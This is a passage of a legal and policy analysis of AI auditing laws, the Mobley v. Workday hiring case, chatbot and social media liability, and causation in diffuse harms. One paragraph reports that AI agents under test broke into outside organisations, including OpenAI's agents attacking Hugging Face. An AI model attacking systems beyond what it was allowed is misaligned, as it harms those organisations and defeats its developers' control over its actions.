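California regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, auditors who want the state's designation must disclose their methods and show their expertise. The state must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to these standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

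AB 1405's rules on auditor independence became weaker before it passed. In April 2025 a California Assembly committee proposed tighter limits on movement between auditors and the companies they audit, while an industry group warned that audits were costly and the field still young. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while they are taking part in the audit, though it also has a general rule against conflicts of interest. Unless the general rule prevents it, an auditor could therefore give a client a favourable report and apply for a job there days later.

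California's AB 1405 can exempt licensed accountants from some of its disclosure and independence rules because a state board already regulates them. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms may reduce ambitious technical work to standard procedures or lose it in chains of subcontractors. The exemption could give those firms an advantage, though it also spares them from following two sets of professional rules.

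Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's technology commission to study a framework for independent verification of AI systems. The state has not licensed any verifiers, but if the commission recommends a framework, it must also assess whether licensing them is feasible and which agency could do it. The General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, which contains the same instructions, set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the report.

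Under an accord with the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells such assessments, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her question is fair, though her firm would benefit from stricter accreditation.

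The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines much as California's SB 53 does, so they would not cover small losses spread over millions of people. California's two audit laws are broader because their definition of AI includes hiring filters. An auditor could check an employer's controls against the state's discrimination law, but only if the employer wanted the audit.

### A stronger proposal and its critics

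*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter system for the most advanced AI developers. It would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and their conclusions would lapse when the system changed too much.

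The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, so a reader would know how much the auditor had taken on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, which the most advanced developers should reach soon, requires deeper access and less reliance on the company's word. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

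The paper proposes that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a favourable opinion, and observe cooling-off periods in both directions. It also proposes an oversight body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect accounting firms. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. The Gujarat reform included such an alternative, but the new state laws omit it, along with other parts of that reform. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, though much of what they propose would make their own work harder.

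The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of a law whose scope is too narrow to change much. Illinois's approach also seems too narrow to do much about diffuse harm. Brundage and colleagues' proposal is less open to this criticism because it includes social effects, but its focus on the leading developers would leave out most employers and lenders that use AI.

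An older criticism is that a weak audit can do more damage than no audit. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that falsely assure people that a company is following norms or laws. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google had to obtain under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against Google in several cases during the same period, including some that suggested it had broken wiretapping laws. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, which is also the main weakness of the Illinois audit.

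Independence isn't enough if the company can ignore the result. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by two outsiders, one of them a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. Their final report, in 2020, called the company's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change called the report's recommendations "a road map without a vehicle". Facebook promised to adopt more of them but not all, and nothing in the arrangement could force it to adopt the rest.

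## Who can be held liable under existing law

A court, unlike Facebook's civil rights auditors, can order a company to pay damages, but only if the harm fits a type of claim the law already recognises. A rejected job applicant would normally sue for discrimination. Parents whose child died after long conversations with a chatbot would sue over a defective product or for negligence. The harm to a user who loses two minutes of sleep a night does not fit any of these claims well.

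### Discrimination without intent

The EEOC accused iTutorGroup of deliberate discrimination, which is hard to prove when an employer uses a machine-learning filter that nobody designed to favor younger applicants. US law also allows disparate impact claims, which don't require proof of intent. The claimant must show a significant disparity between groups, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the disparity. An audit's impact ratios and significance tests are evidence of the disparity itself. An employer that defends the practice as job-related must also show that the business needs it, but in an age case it only has to show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

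Disparate-impact claims suit systemic harm better than most claims do because they rely on statistical evidence. But they protect only groups that share a trait such as race, sex or age. If thousands of employers used the same hiring filter and it marked down people who had changed careers, those people could be shut out of an entire industry and still have no discrimination claim, unless the filter also disadvantaged a protected group.

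### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring tools and got none of them. According to Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, some rejections allegedly came within hours. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and the court has not yet decided whether they do.

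Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers, so the court first had to decide whether a vendor can be liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, as the law firm Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) explains. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), she reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

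The agent theory doesn't cover software that merely applies an employer's own criteria, which Lin compared to a spreadsheet. If iTutorGroup had entered its age limits into licensed software, the vendor would probably not have been liable under this theory.

In May 2025 Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. Her order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), covers people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically. She treated the injury as the loss of an equal chance to compete, so applicants who want the court to stop the practice don't have to show that they would have got the job, though those who want money may have to show more.

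Two rulings in 2026 widened the case. In March, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only existing employees can, so a higher court might reverse her. In June, she let claims under California law proceed, even for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters. That law makes an agent liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are also liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

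The claimants' bigger problem is getting evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The tests stayed secret even though Workday mentions them in a fact sheet. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of such tests to keep them privileged. The advice is sensible for defendants, but following it could keep the best evidence of what a company knew out of court. The judge also considered that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator, so companies may find it harder to withhold an audit that the law requires them to file.

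She also found that Workday does not control its customers' data on applicants. Some of the outside parties the claimants subpoenaed for this data had told them to get it from Workday. In July the court added that Workday does not possess the data either, because the data, although stored on Workday's servers, is in password-protected accounts that Workday cannot freely open under its contracts (Strydom, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, 2026).

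In September the claimants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes, which could include millions of people. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. Workday also argues that the claimants' expert had no age data to analyse and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

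Workday also points out that the claimants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because most applications fail anyway. In 2024 employers made about 27 million offers on 356 million applications through Workday, or roughly one for every 13. The missing records are needed to tell whether a filter cuts older applicants' chances by a fifth, because a list of failures from people who joined a lawsuit can't show that.

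### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case, citing guidance on AI hiring tools that it later deleted (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law.

In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that its disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), under the opinion an employer would only have to show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would be presumed to be job-related. Many hiring filters could meet that standard. The EEOC has since sent the White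 House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule of thumb (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

The department's concern has some basis, because an employer that fears a low impact ratio may be tempted to favour candidates by race, which is itself unlawful. But an employer can also respond by dropping a criterion that doesn't predict performance. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims. Applicants can still sue, but a federal agency is less likely to investigate their claims.

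### Chatbots as products

People injured by a chatbot usually sue for negligence or product liability. In the United States, a manufacturer can be liable for injuries caused by a defective design or a missing warning, often without proof of carelessness. Courts developed these rules for physical goods, so companies have argued that software is not a product.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, held that the app is a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling.

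The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT's design fostered dependence and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use, and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it. The flags could be important evidence of what the company knew, but the parents must prove that a safer design would have made a difference.

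Both families could identify a victim, a product and a severe injury. If a chatbot left a million people slightly lonelier, none of them would have a comparable claim. People who lost sleep would face the same problem, although claimants in the social media addiction trials argue that feed design made particular young people ill.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects internet companies from being treated as the publisher of information that others provide. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that a search engine's AI summaries differ from its links because the AI rewrites other people's words. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a chatbot's replies. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case.

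Feeds are harder to classify, because users write the posts and the platform chooses who sees them. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because they were challenging Snap's own design. Another appeals court held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations to a ten-year-old were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. A third appeals court rejected a similar argument about Facebook's algorithm in 2025. The outcome of a claim over a harmful feed may therefore depend on where the claimant sues.

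A platform that loses the protection of Section 230 can still raise a First Amendment defence. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's curation of posts can be protected expression. The more a court treats a feed as the platform's own speech, the more it weakens the Section 230 defence and strengthens the First Amendment one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Claimants do best when they challenge design choices that convey no message, such as the lack of age checks.

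### Blaming the AI, and a federal proposal

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out a similar defence by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create any new claim, and defendants can still dispute causation, say that the harm was unforeseeable, or argue that another company was at fault.

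The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the dispute over whether software is a product by defining AI systems as products under federal law. Developers could be liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, and operators for substantially modifying a system or intentionally misusing it. The bill would cover some psychological harm as well as physical injury, and would let injured people, the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue. Lawsuits by attorneys general would help where each person's loss is small, but they would still require proof that the system caused the loss.

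### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, new rules make manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. The rules apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older products. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which for an AI system means its developer. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases a warehouse or delivery company, a distributor or an online marketplace. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer.

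A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, unless the cause was an update, or a missing security update, within its control.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect in any of three situations:

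- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. Nobody yet knows how much evidence courts will require to show this likelihood, and the answer may decide a claim against a chatbot's developer.

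The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Only people, not companies, can claim. A teenager with diagnosed depression might qualify, but 45 million users who each lost two minutes of sleep would not. According to the preamble, discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability on their own, which rules out claims like Mobley's. The directive also does not cover damage to public debate, since this injures no particular person.

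Governments had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, its courts must read existing law in line with the directive where they can, but a claimant can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025. Under the old rules, Germany capped a manufacturer's liability at €85 million for all injuries from the same defect. The new directive allows no such cap, so a manufacturer could owe more than that if a faulty update reaches millions of people.

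### When the harm is a false statement

The preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though a reader was injured after following its health column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. A chatbot's bad medical advice could count as information, like the column, or as a software malfunction, and the directive does not settle which. Conway made much the same distinction in Florida.

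A person can instead sue over the statement itself. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, treating them as the company's own statements. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. In 2025 a court in Georgia accepted a similar argument when it rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong.

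The German ruling could have a wide effect. Schneier calculates that Google produces about 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on 5 trillion searches a year and errors in 10% of summaries. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Schneier also accepts that most errors are harmless. Defamation law helps people like the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google because a summary falsely called him a sex offender, but it gives no claim to a million voters if a summary slightly misinforms them about how a tax works.

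### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to fill some of these gaps. It would have applied to claims under national negligence rules, including claims by companies and, where national law allowed them, claims over discrimination. Courts could have ordered developers and operators of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care and that the AI's output had caused the damage, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the output.

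That presumption would have helped a job applicant who could show that a developer had skipped required tests but couldn't show how this affected their score. It would have helped users who lost sleep very little.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that autumn. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive made a further law unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

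Reports that AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests revived the debate in autumn 2026. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named Voss, Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak among the members of Parliament who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the AI Act is sufficient to address the risks of autonomous agents.

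The critics have a point about compensation. If agents under test attacked a European company the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company could not use the Product Liability Directive, both because it is a company and because a system under test may not yet be on the market. The company would have to prove negligence under national law, using records that the developer holds.

### Duties and evidence in different hands

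Each of these routes divides responsibility differently between developer and operator:

| Route | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| US discrimination law | Liable as an agent if its AI takes part in hiring decisions, on Lin's rulings so far | Liable as the employer |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Liable for defective design and inadequate warnings | Liable after substantial modification or intentional misuse |
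| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable as the manufacturer | Liable after substantial modification |
| National negligence law in Europe | Liable for its own carelessness | Liable for its own carelessness |

The EEOC has made clear that employers are liable for their vendors' mistakes, according to a lawyer quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Yet an employer may be unable to explain the decision it has to defend. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions it received, the settings or the cutoff score. If a rejected applicant sues months later, the vendor may have already replaced the model.

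The employer can't count on the vendor's tests, since Workday's were privileged. Strydom concludes that an employer needs its own evidence that its screening is fair. A large employer could insist on a contract requiring the vendor to record the version and cutoff behind each decision and to release that record when someone challenges the decision, but a small business probably lacks the bargaining power.

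With chatbots, the developer usually has the records and the family doesn't. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint in *Emma Doe v. Google*, a case about a 13-year-old's use of the Gemini chatbot, relies on her school's logs of what she typed. Those logs include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. The EU's new disclosure rules would help in such a case, but they cover only evidence the defendant has, so a developer that kept no logs would have none to disclose.

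## Proving causation when harm is spread over many people

A developer's logs can show what a user watched or typed, but not that the product made the user ill. A claimant has to prove that a system can cause this kind of harm (general causation) and that it caused this person's harm (specific causation). Studies of large groups can settle general causation, but they provide much less evidence about any one person, because depression and insomnia also have causes unrelated to social media feeds.

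General causation was still in dispute in Tennessee's lawsuit against Meta. A company safety executive told jurors in August 2026 that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but knew of no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*.

To prove specific causation, a doctor typically lists the possible causes of the claimant's illness and eliminates as many as the evidence allows. This works well for a rare disease with one main cause, but for a depressed teenager it may leave bullying, a difficult home, a family history of depression and several apps as possible causes.

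### How 4,000 victims can all lose

Suppose a million teenagers use a feed, and the number who develop depression in a year rises from 10 to 14 per 1,000. Of the 14,000 cases, 10,000 would have happened anyway and the feed caused 4,000, but nobody can tell which. The probability that the feed caused a given claimant's depression (PC) depends on the relative risk (RR), which is 14/10, or 1.4:

PC = (RR − 1)/RR = 0.4/1.4 ≈ 29%

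A claimant normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm. If a company caused 4,000 of 14,000 cases and the claimants had only those figures as evidence, each could show only a 29% chance that the company caused their harm. All 14,000 would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 4,000 cases it caused.

The probability that a product caused a particular claimant's harm passes 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. In 1995 a US appeals court applied that test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, requiring the claimants to show that a morning-sickness drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Other courts accept a smaller increase if evidence about the individual claimant makes up for it. The rule can also make a company pay too much. If depression rose from 10 to 21 cases per 1,000 people, the probability for each claimant would be 52%, and the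 company would owe full compensation for 21,000 cases although it caused only 11,000.

Under proportional liability, each claimant receives a share of their loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it. If a company's feed caused 4,000 of 14,000 cases of depression, and each case costs the person $50,000, the company pays each of the 14,000 people about $14,286. The total is $200 million, which equals the cost of the 4,000 cases the feed caused. But the people it harmed recover less than a third of their losses, and most of the money goes to people it didn't harm.

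### What the calculation assumes

The total is right only if the feed caused the whole increase. If 12 per 1,000 of these teenagers would have become depressed without it, the true probability is 2/14, or 14%, and the company would pay twice what it should. The calculation also assumes that all 14,000 people sue and that their losses are equal on average. If one in ten sues, the company pays for a tenth of the harm.

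It also assumes that the feed never prevents depression and never merely brings it on earlier. Suppose the feed causes 5,000 cases and prevents 1,000 others, perhaps by connecting isolated teenagers with friends. The total is still 14,000, but the feed caused 36% of those cases. Payments based on 29% would cover the net harm to the population but undercompensate the people who became ill.

The most important assumption in practice is that all users face the same increase in risk. Suppose instead that the whole effect falls on 100,000 heavy users, whose rate rises from 10 to 50 per 1,000. They account for 5,000 cases, 4,000 of them caused by the feed, so there is an 80% probability that the feed caused any one heavy user's harm, and each could win under the ordinary rule. The other 9,000 claimants would have no valid claim. The outcome could therefore depend on whether usage logs identify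 the heavy users, even without any change in the law.

### Legal ways around the problem

Courts have relaxed the ordinary rule for proving causation in several situations. A useful test case for these exceptions is a hypothetical teenager who spends 60% of her screen time on one platform, 30% on a second and 10% on a third. Together, the three platforms raise her risk of depression from 10 to 14 per 1,000.

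**Shifting the burden of proof.** In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove who had fired it. California's Supreme Court held each of them liable unless he could prove that he hadn't caused the injury. The teenager is in a weaker position because nobody doubted that one of the two hunters had caused the injury, but her depression may have nothing to do with any platform.

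Shifting the burden of proof may not help a plaintiff even if the platforms caused her illness. Suppose she loses 20 minutes of sleep to each of three platforms, and becomes ill if she loses more than 30 in total. Each company can truthfully say that without its app she would still have lost 40 minutes and become ill. To hold the companies liable, a court would have to treat the three platforms as joint causes.

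British courts have gone further for mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords held employers liable for materially increasing a worker's risk, even though nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, a form of proportional liability, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within months. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held a company fully liable for raising a woman's risk by 18%, which gives a probability of causation of only about 15%. These rulings depart far from the ordinary rule, but British judges have kept the exception narrow.

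California's Supreme Court adopted market-share liability in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women had sued over DES, a drug their mothers took during pregnancy. As many as 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years the women couldn't identify which one had made the drug their mothers took. The court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay according to its own share unless it proved it hadn't made the drug that the plaintiff's mother took.

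Feeds differ from one platform to another, whereas DES was essentially identical whichever company made it. The teenager also knows which platforms she used, so a court could divide responsibility by her screen time on each. With a loss of $50,000 and a 29% probability of causation, the three platforms would pay about $8,571, $4,286 and $1,429. That division is fair only if an hour on each platform does equal harm. Market share also helps a court decide only which company should pay, not whether the product caused the harm. Doctors had linked DES to a vaginal cancer that was otherwise very rare in young women, but depression does not point to a particular cause in that way.

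A hospital's failure to diagnose Leslie Herskovits's lung cancer reduced his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, but in 1983 Washington's Supreme Court let his family's claim proceed. Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, many American courts now treat the lost chance as the injury and award a proportionate share of the damages.

In the example, a user's chance of avoiding depression falls from 99.0% to 98.6%. Under this approach, a million users could each claim 0.4% of $50,000, or $200, for the same total of $200 million. The money would go to everyone exposed instead of only those who became ill. However, courts have mostly confined this approach to medical negligence, where a doctor has agreed to protect the patient's chances.

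A state or city can sue a company for **public nuisance** if it unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, such as clean air. The court can order the company to pay for repairing the damage, and nobody has to prove which residents it harmed. If several platforms are involved, the state would argue that each one contributed substantially to the problem, and the court would still have to decide each company's share of the cost.

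The opioid cases show how unreliable nuisance claims are on appeal. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million in 2019, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. A federal judge ordered three pharmacy chains to pay two Ohio counties $650.6 million, but Ohio's Supreme Court later ruled that a state statute barred such claims. Even so, the threat of liability led drug companies, distributors and pharmacies to agree to more than $50 billion in settlements, far more than the total from judgments that survived.

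### The social media trials of 2026

Thousands of American lawsuits accuse social media companies of harming young people, according to Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026). Courts try a few representative cases, called bellwethers, to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

The first bellwether trial for individual plaintiffs, in Los Angeles, involved a young woman who said she had become addicted to Meta's and Google's platforms as a child. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. On 25 March the jury found Meta and Google liable for harming her mental health, with damages of $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube, which Google owns, followed days later (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over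 users' social media addiction* (2026)).

California law helped the plaintiff because a negligence claimant has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not that it was the only cause. A small average effect in the population can also include a large effect on one vulnerable person. The verdict applies to her, so it doesn't establish how many other users the platforms harmed.

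The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict. Meta settled with one of the two teenage claimants during jury selection (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026), and Snap settled with both days later.

New Mexico sued Meta on behalf of the whole state. On 24 March a jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its apps. The penalty was $375 million. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million for public nuisance, $420 million of which must be spent on treating young people (Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026)). The two amounts total $942 million, which is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit.

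Biedscheid compared Meta to a factory emitting "noxious pollution", according to TechRadar's *New Mexico judge calls Meta a 'public nuisance'*. He also limited minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026). Meta said it would appeal, and the opioid rulings suggest the nuisance award is vulnerable.

In a second New Mexico case, unrelated to addiction, a jury found in September that Meta had wilfully misled users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech 43,899,720 times (Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*). The maximum penalty was $5,000 per violation, or about $219 billion in total. In October another judge set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The debt grows by 15% a year until Meta pays (Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

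The federal cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of deliberately addicting children, hiding the risks and collecting data on under-13s without parental consent. Four of those states went to trial in August 2026. About a week later, Meta settled with 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). It agreed to a daily time limit for children, no push notifications during school hours and stronger age checks. It also agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, 2026, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*), or 8.5% of its 2025 revenue. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts considered unlikely or even impossible.

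More than 1,600 school districts also sued to recover the cost of helping affected students and dealing with disruption. Breathitt County in Kentucky, the first district due for trial, settled in May for $27.01 million from four companies. YouTube has since reached a provisional deal of about $3 billion with the districts, while Tucson's case is due for trial in February 2027. For *Taken for a Googley Ride*, Boninger (2026) obtained Google's agreement with Breathitt through a public records request. For $2.01 million, the district gave up future claims over its students' use of many Google products, including the classroom version of the Gemini chatbot. Boninger objects to this, and she seems right, since a settlement about YouTube shouldn't protect Google from claims over a chatbot whose effects nobody yet knows.

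The awards vary with what the claimant had to prove:

| Claim | Required proof of cause | Largest award |
|---|---|---|
| Individual injury | The design was a substantial factor in this person's illness | $6 million |
| Public nuisance | The company contributed to harm across the state | $567 million |
| Consumer deception | None, if the company misled people | $25 billion |

Part of the difference arises because a state sues on behalf of all its residents. For New Mexico's roughly 2.1 million residents, $25 billion is about $12,000 each. Still, the largest award came in the case where the state didn't have to prove that Meta had made anyone ill. Such a penalty avoids the causation problem, but its size depends on how the court counts violations and may not match the harm.

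### What worked as evidence

Internal documents and former employees seem to have mattered most. Company documents were at the centre of Tennessee's case, which also ended in a settlement (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*). The states' investigation followed 2021 newspaper reports, based on leaked documents, that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers. In Oakland, the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company put profit before safety. The Los Angeles jurors did not find Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. This is limited evidence about what persuades courts, because most of the cases settled and the explanation of the Los Angeles verdict comes from the winning lawyer.

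Internal documents can prove what a company knew, and those that describe an experiment can also provide evidence about causation. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The school districts suing Meta alleged that it had buried causal evidence, while Meta said it had stopped the study because its methods were flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. A longer experiment that removed one design feature without telling participants would be much stronger evidence.

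Independent audits don't appear to have played a major part in any of these trials. The closest equivalent was in New Mexico, where state investigators used decoy accounts to pose as children and recorded the sexual material and messages they received. Test accounts like these can't show how often real users have the same experience, or whether it makes them ill.

Internal documents have an advantage over published audits partly because of the rules of evidence. American courts generally let a claimant use a company's own statements against it. A published audit is hearsay if the claimant offers it to prove its findings, so the auditor usually has to testify and face cross-examination.

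The auditor must also qualify as an expert. In its 1993 ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's method is reliable and relevant to the dispute. Judges may ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has a known error rate, and whether other specialists have reviewed or accepted it. Since December 2023, the federal rule has expressly required whoever calls the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these standards. California's courts, which heard the Los Angeles cases, have their own rules against speculative expert opinions.

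A paired test of a hiring filter should do well by these standards, because the auditor can state the error rate and another expert can repeat the test. An audit of a feed may be just as reliable in showing what test accounts saw. But in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion if there is too great a gap between the data and the conclusion. An expert who used test accounts alone to argue that a feed caused a particular girl's depression would probably leave such a gap. Claimants would do better to use the audit to prove exposure, experiments to prove general causation, and medical evidence to prove that the feed caused their own injuries.

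### Suing together

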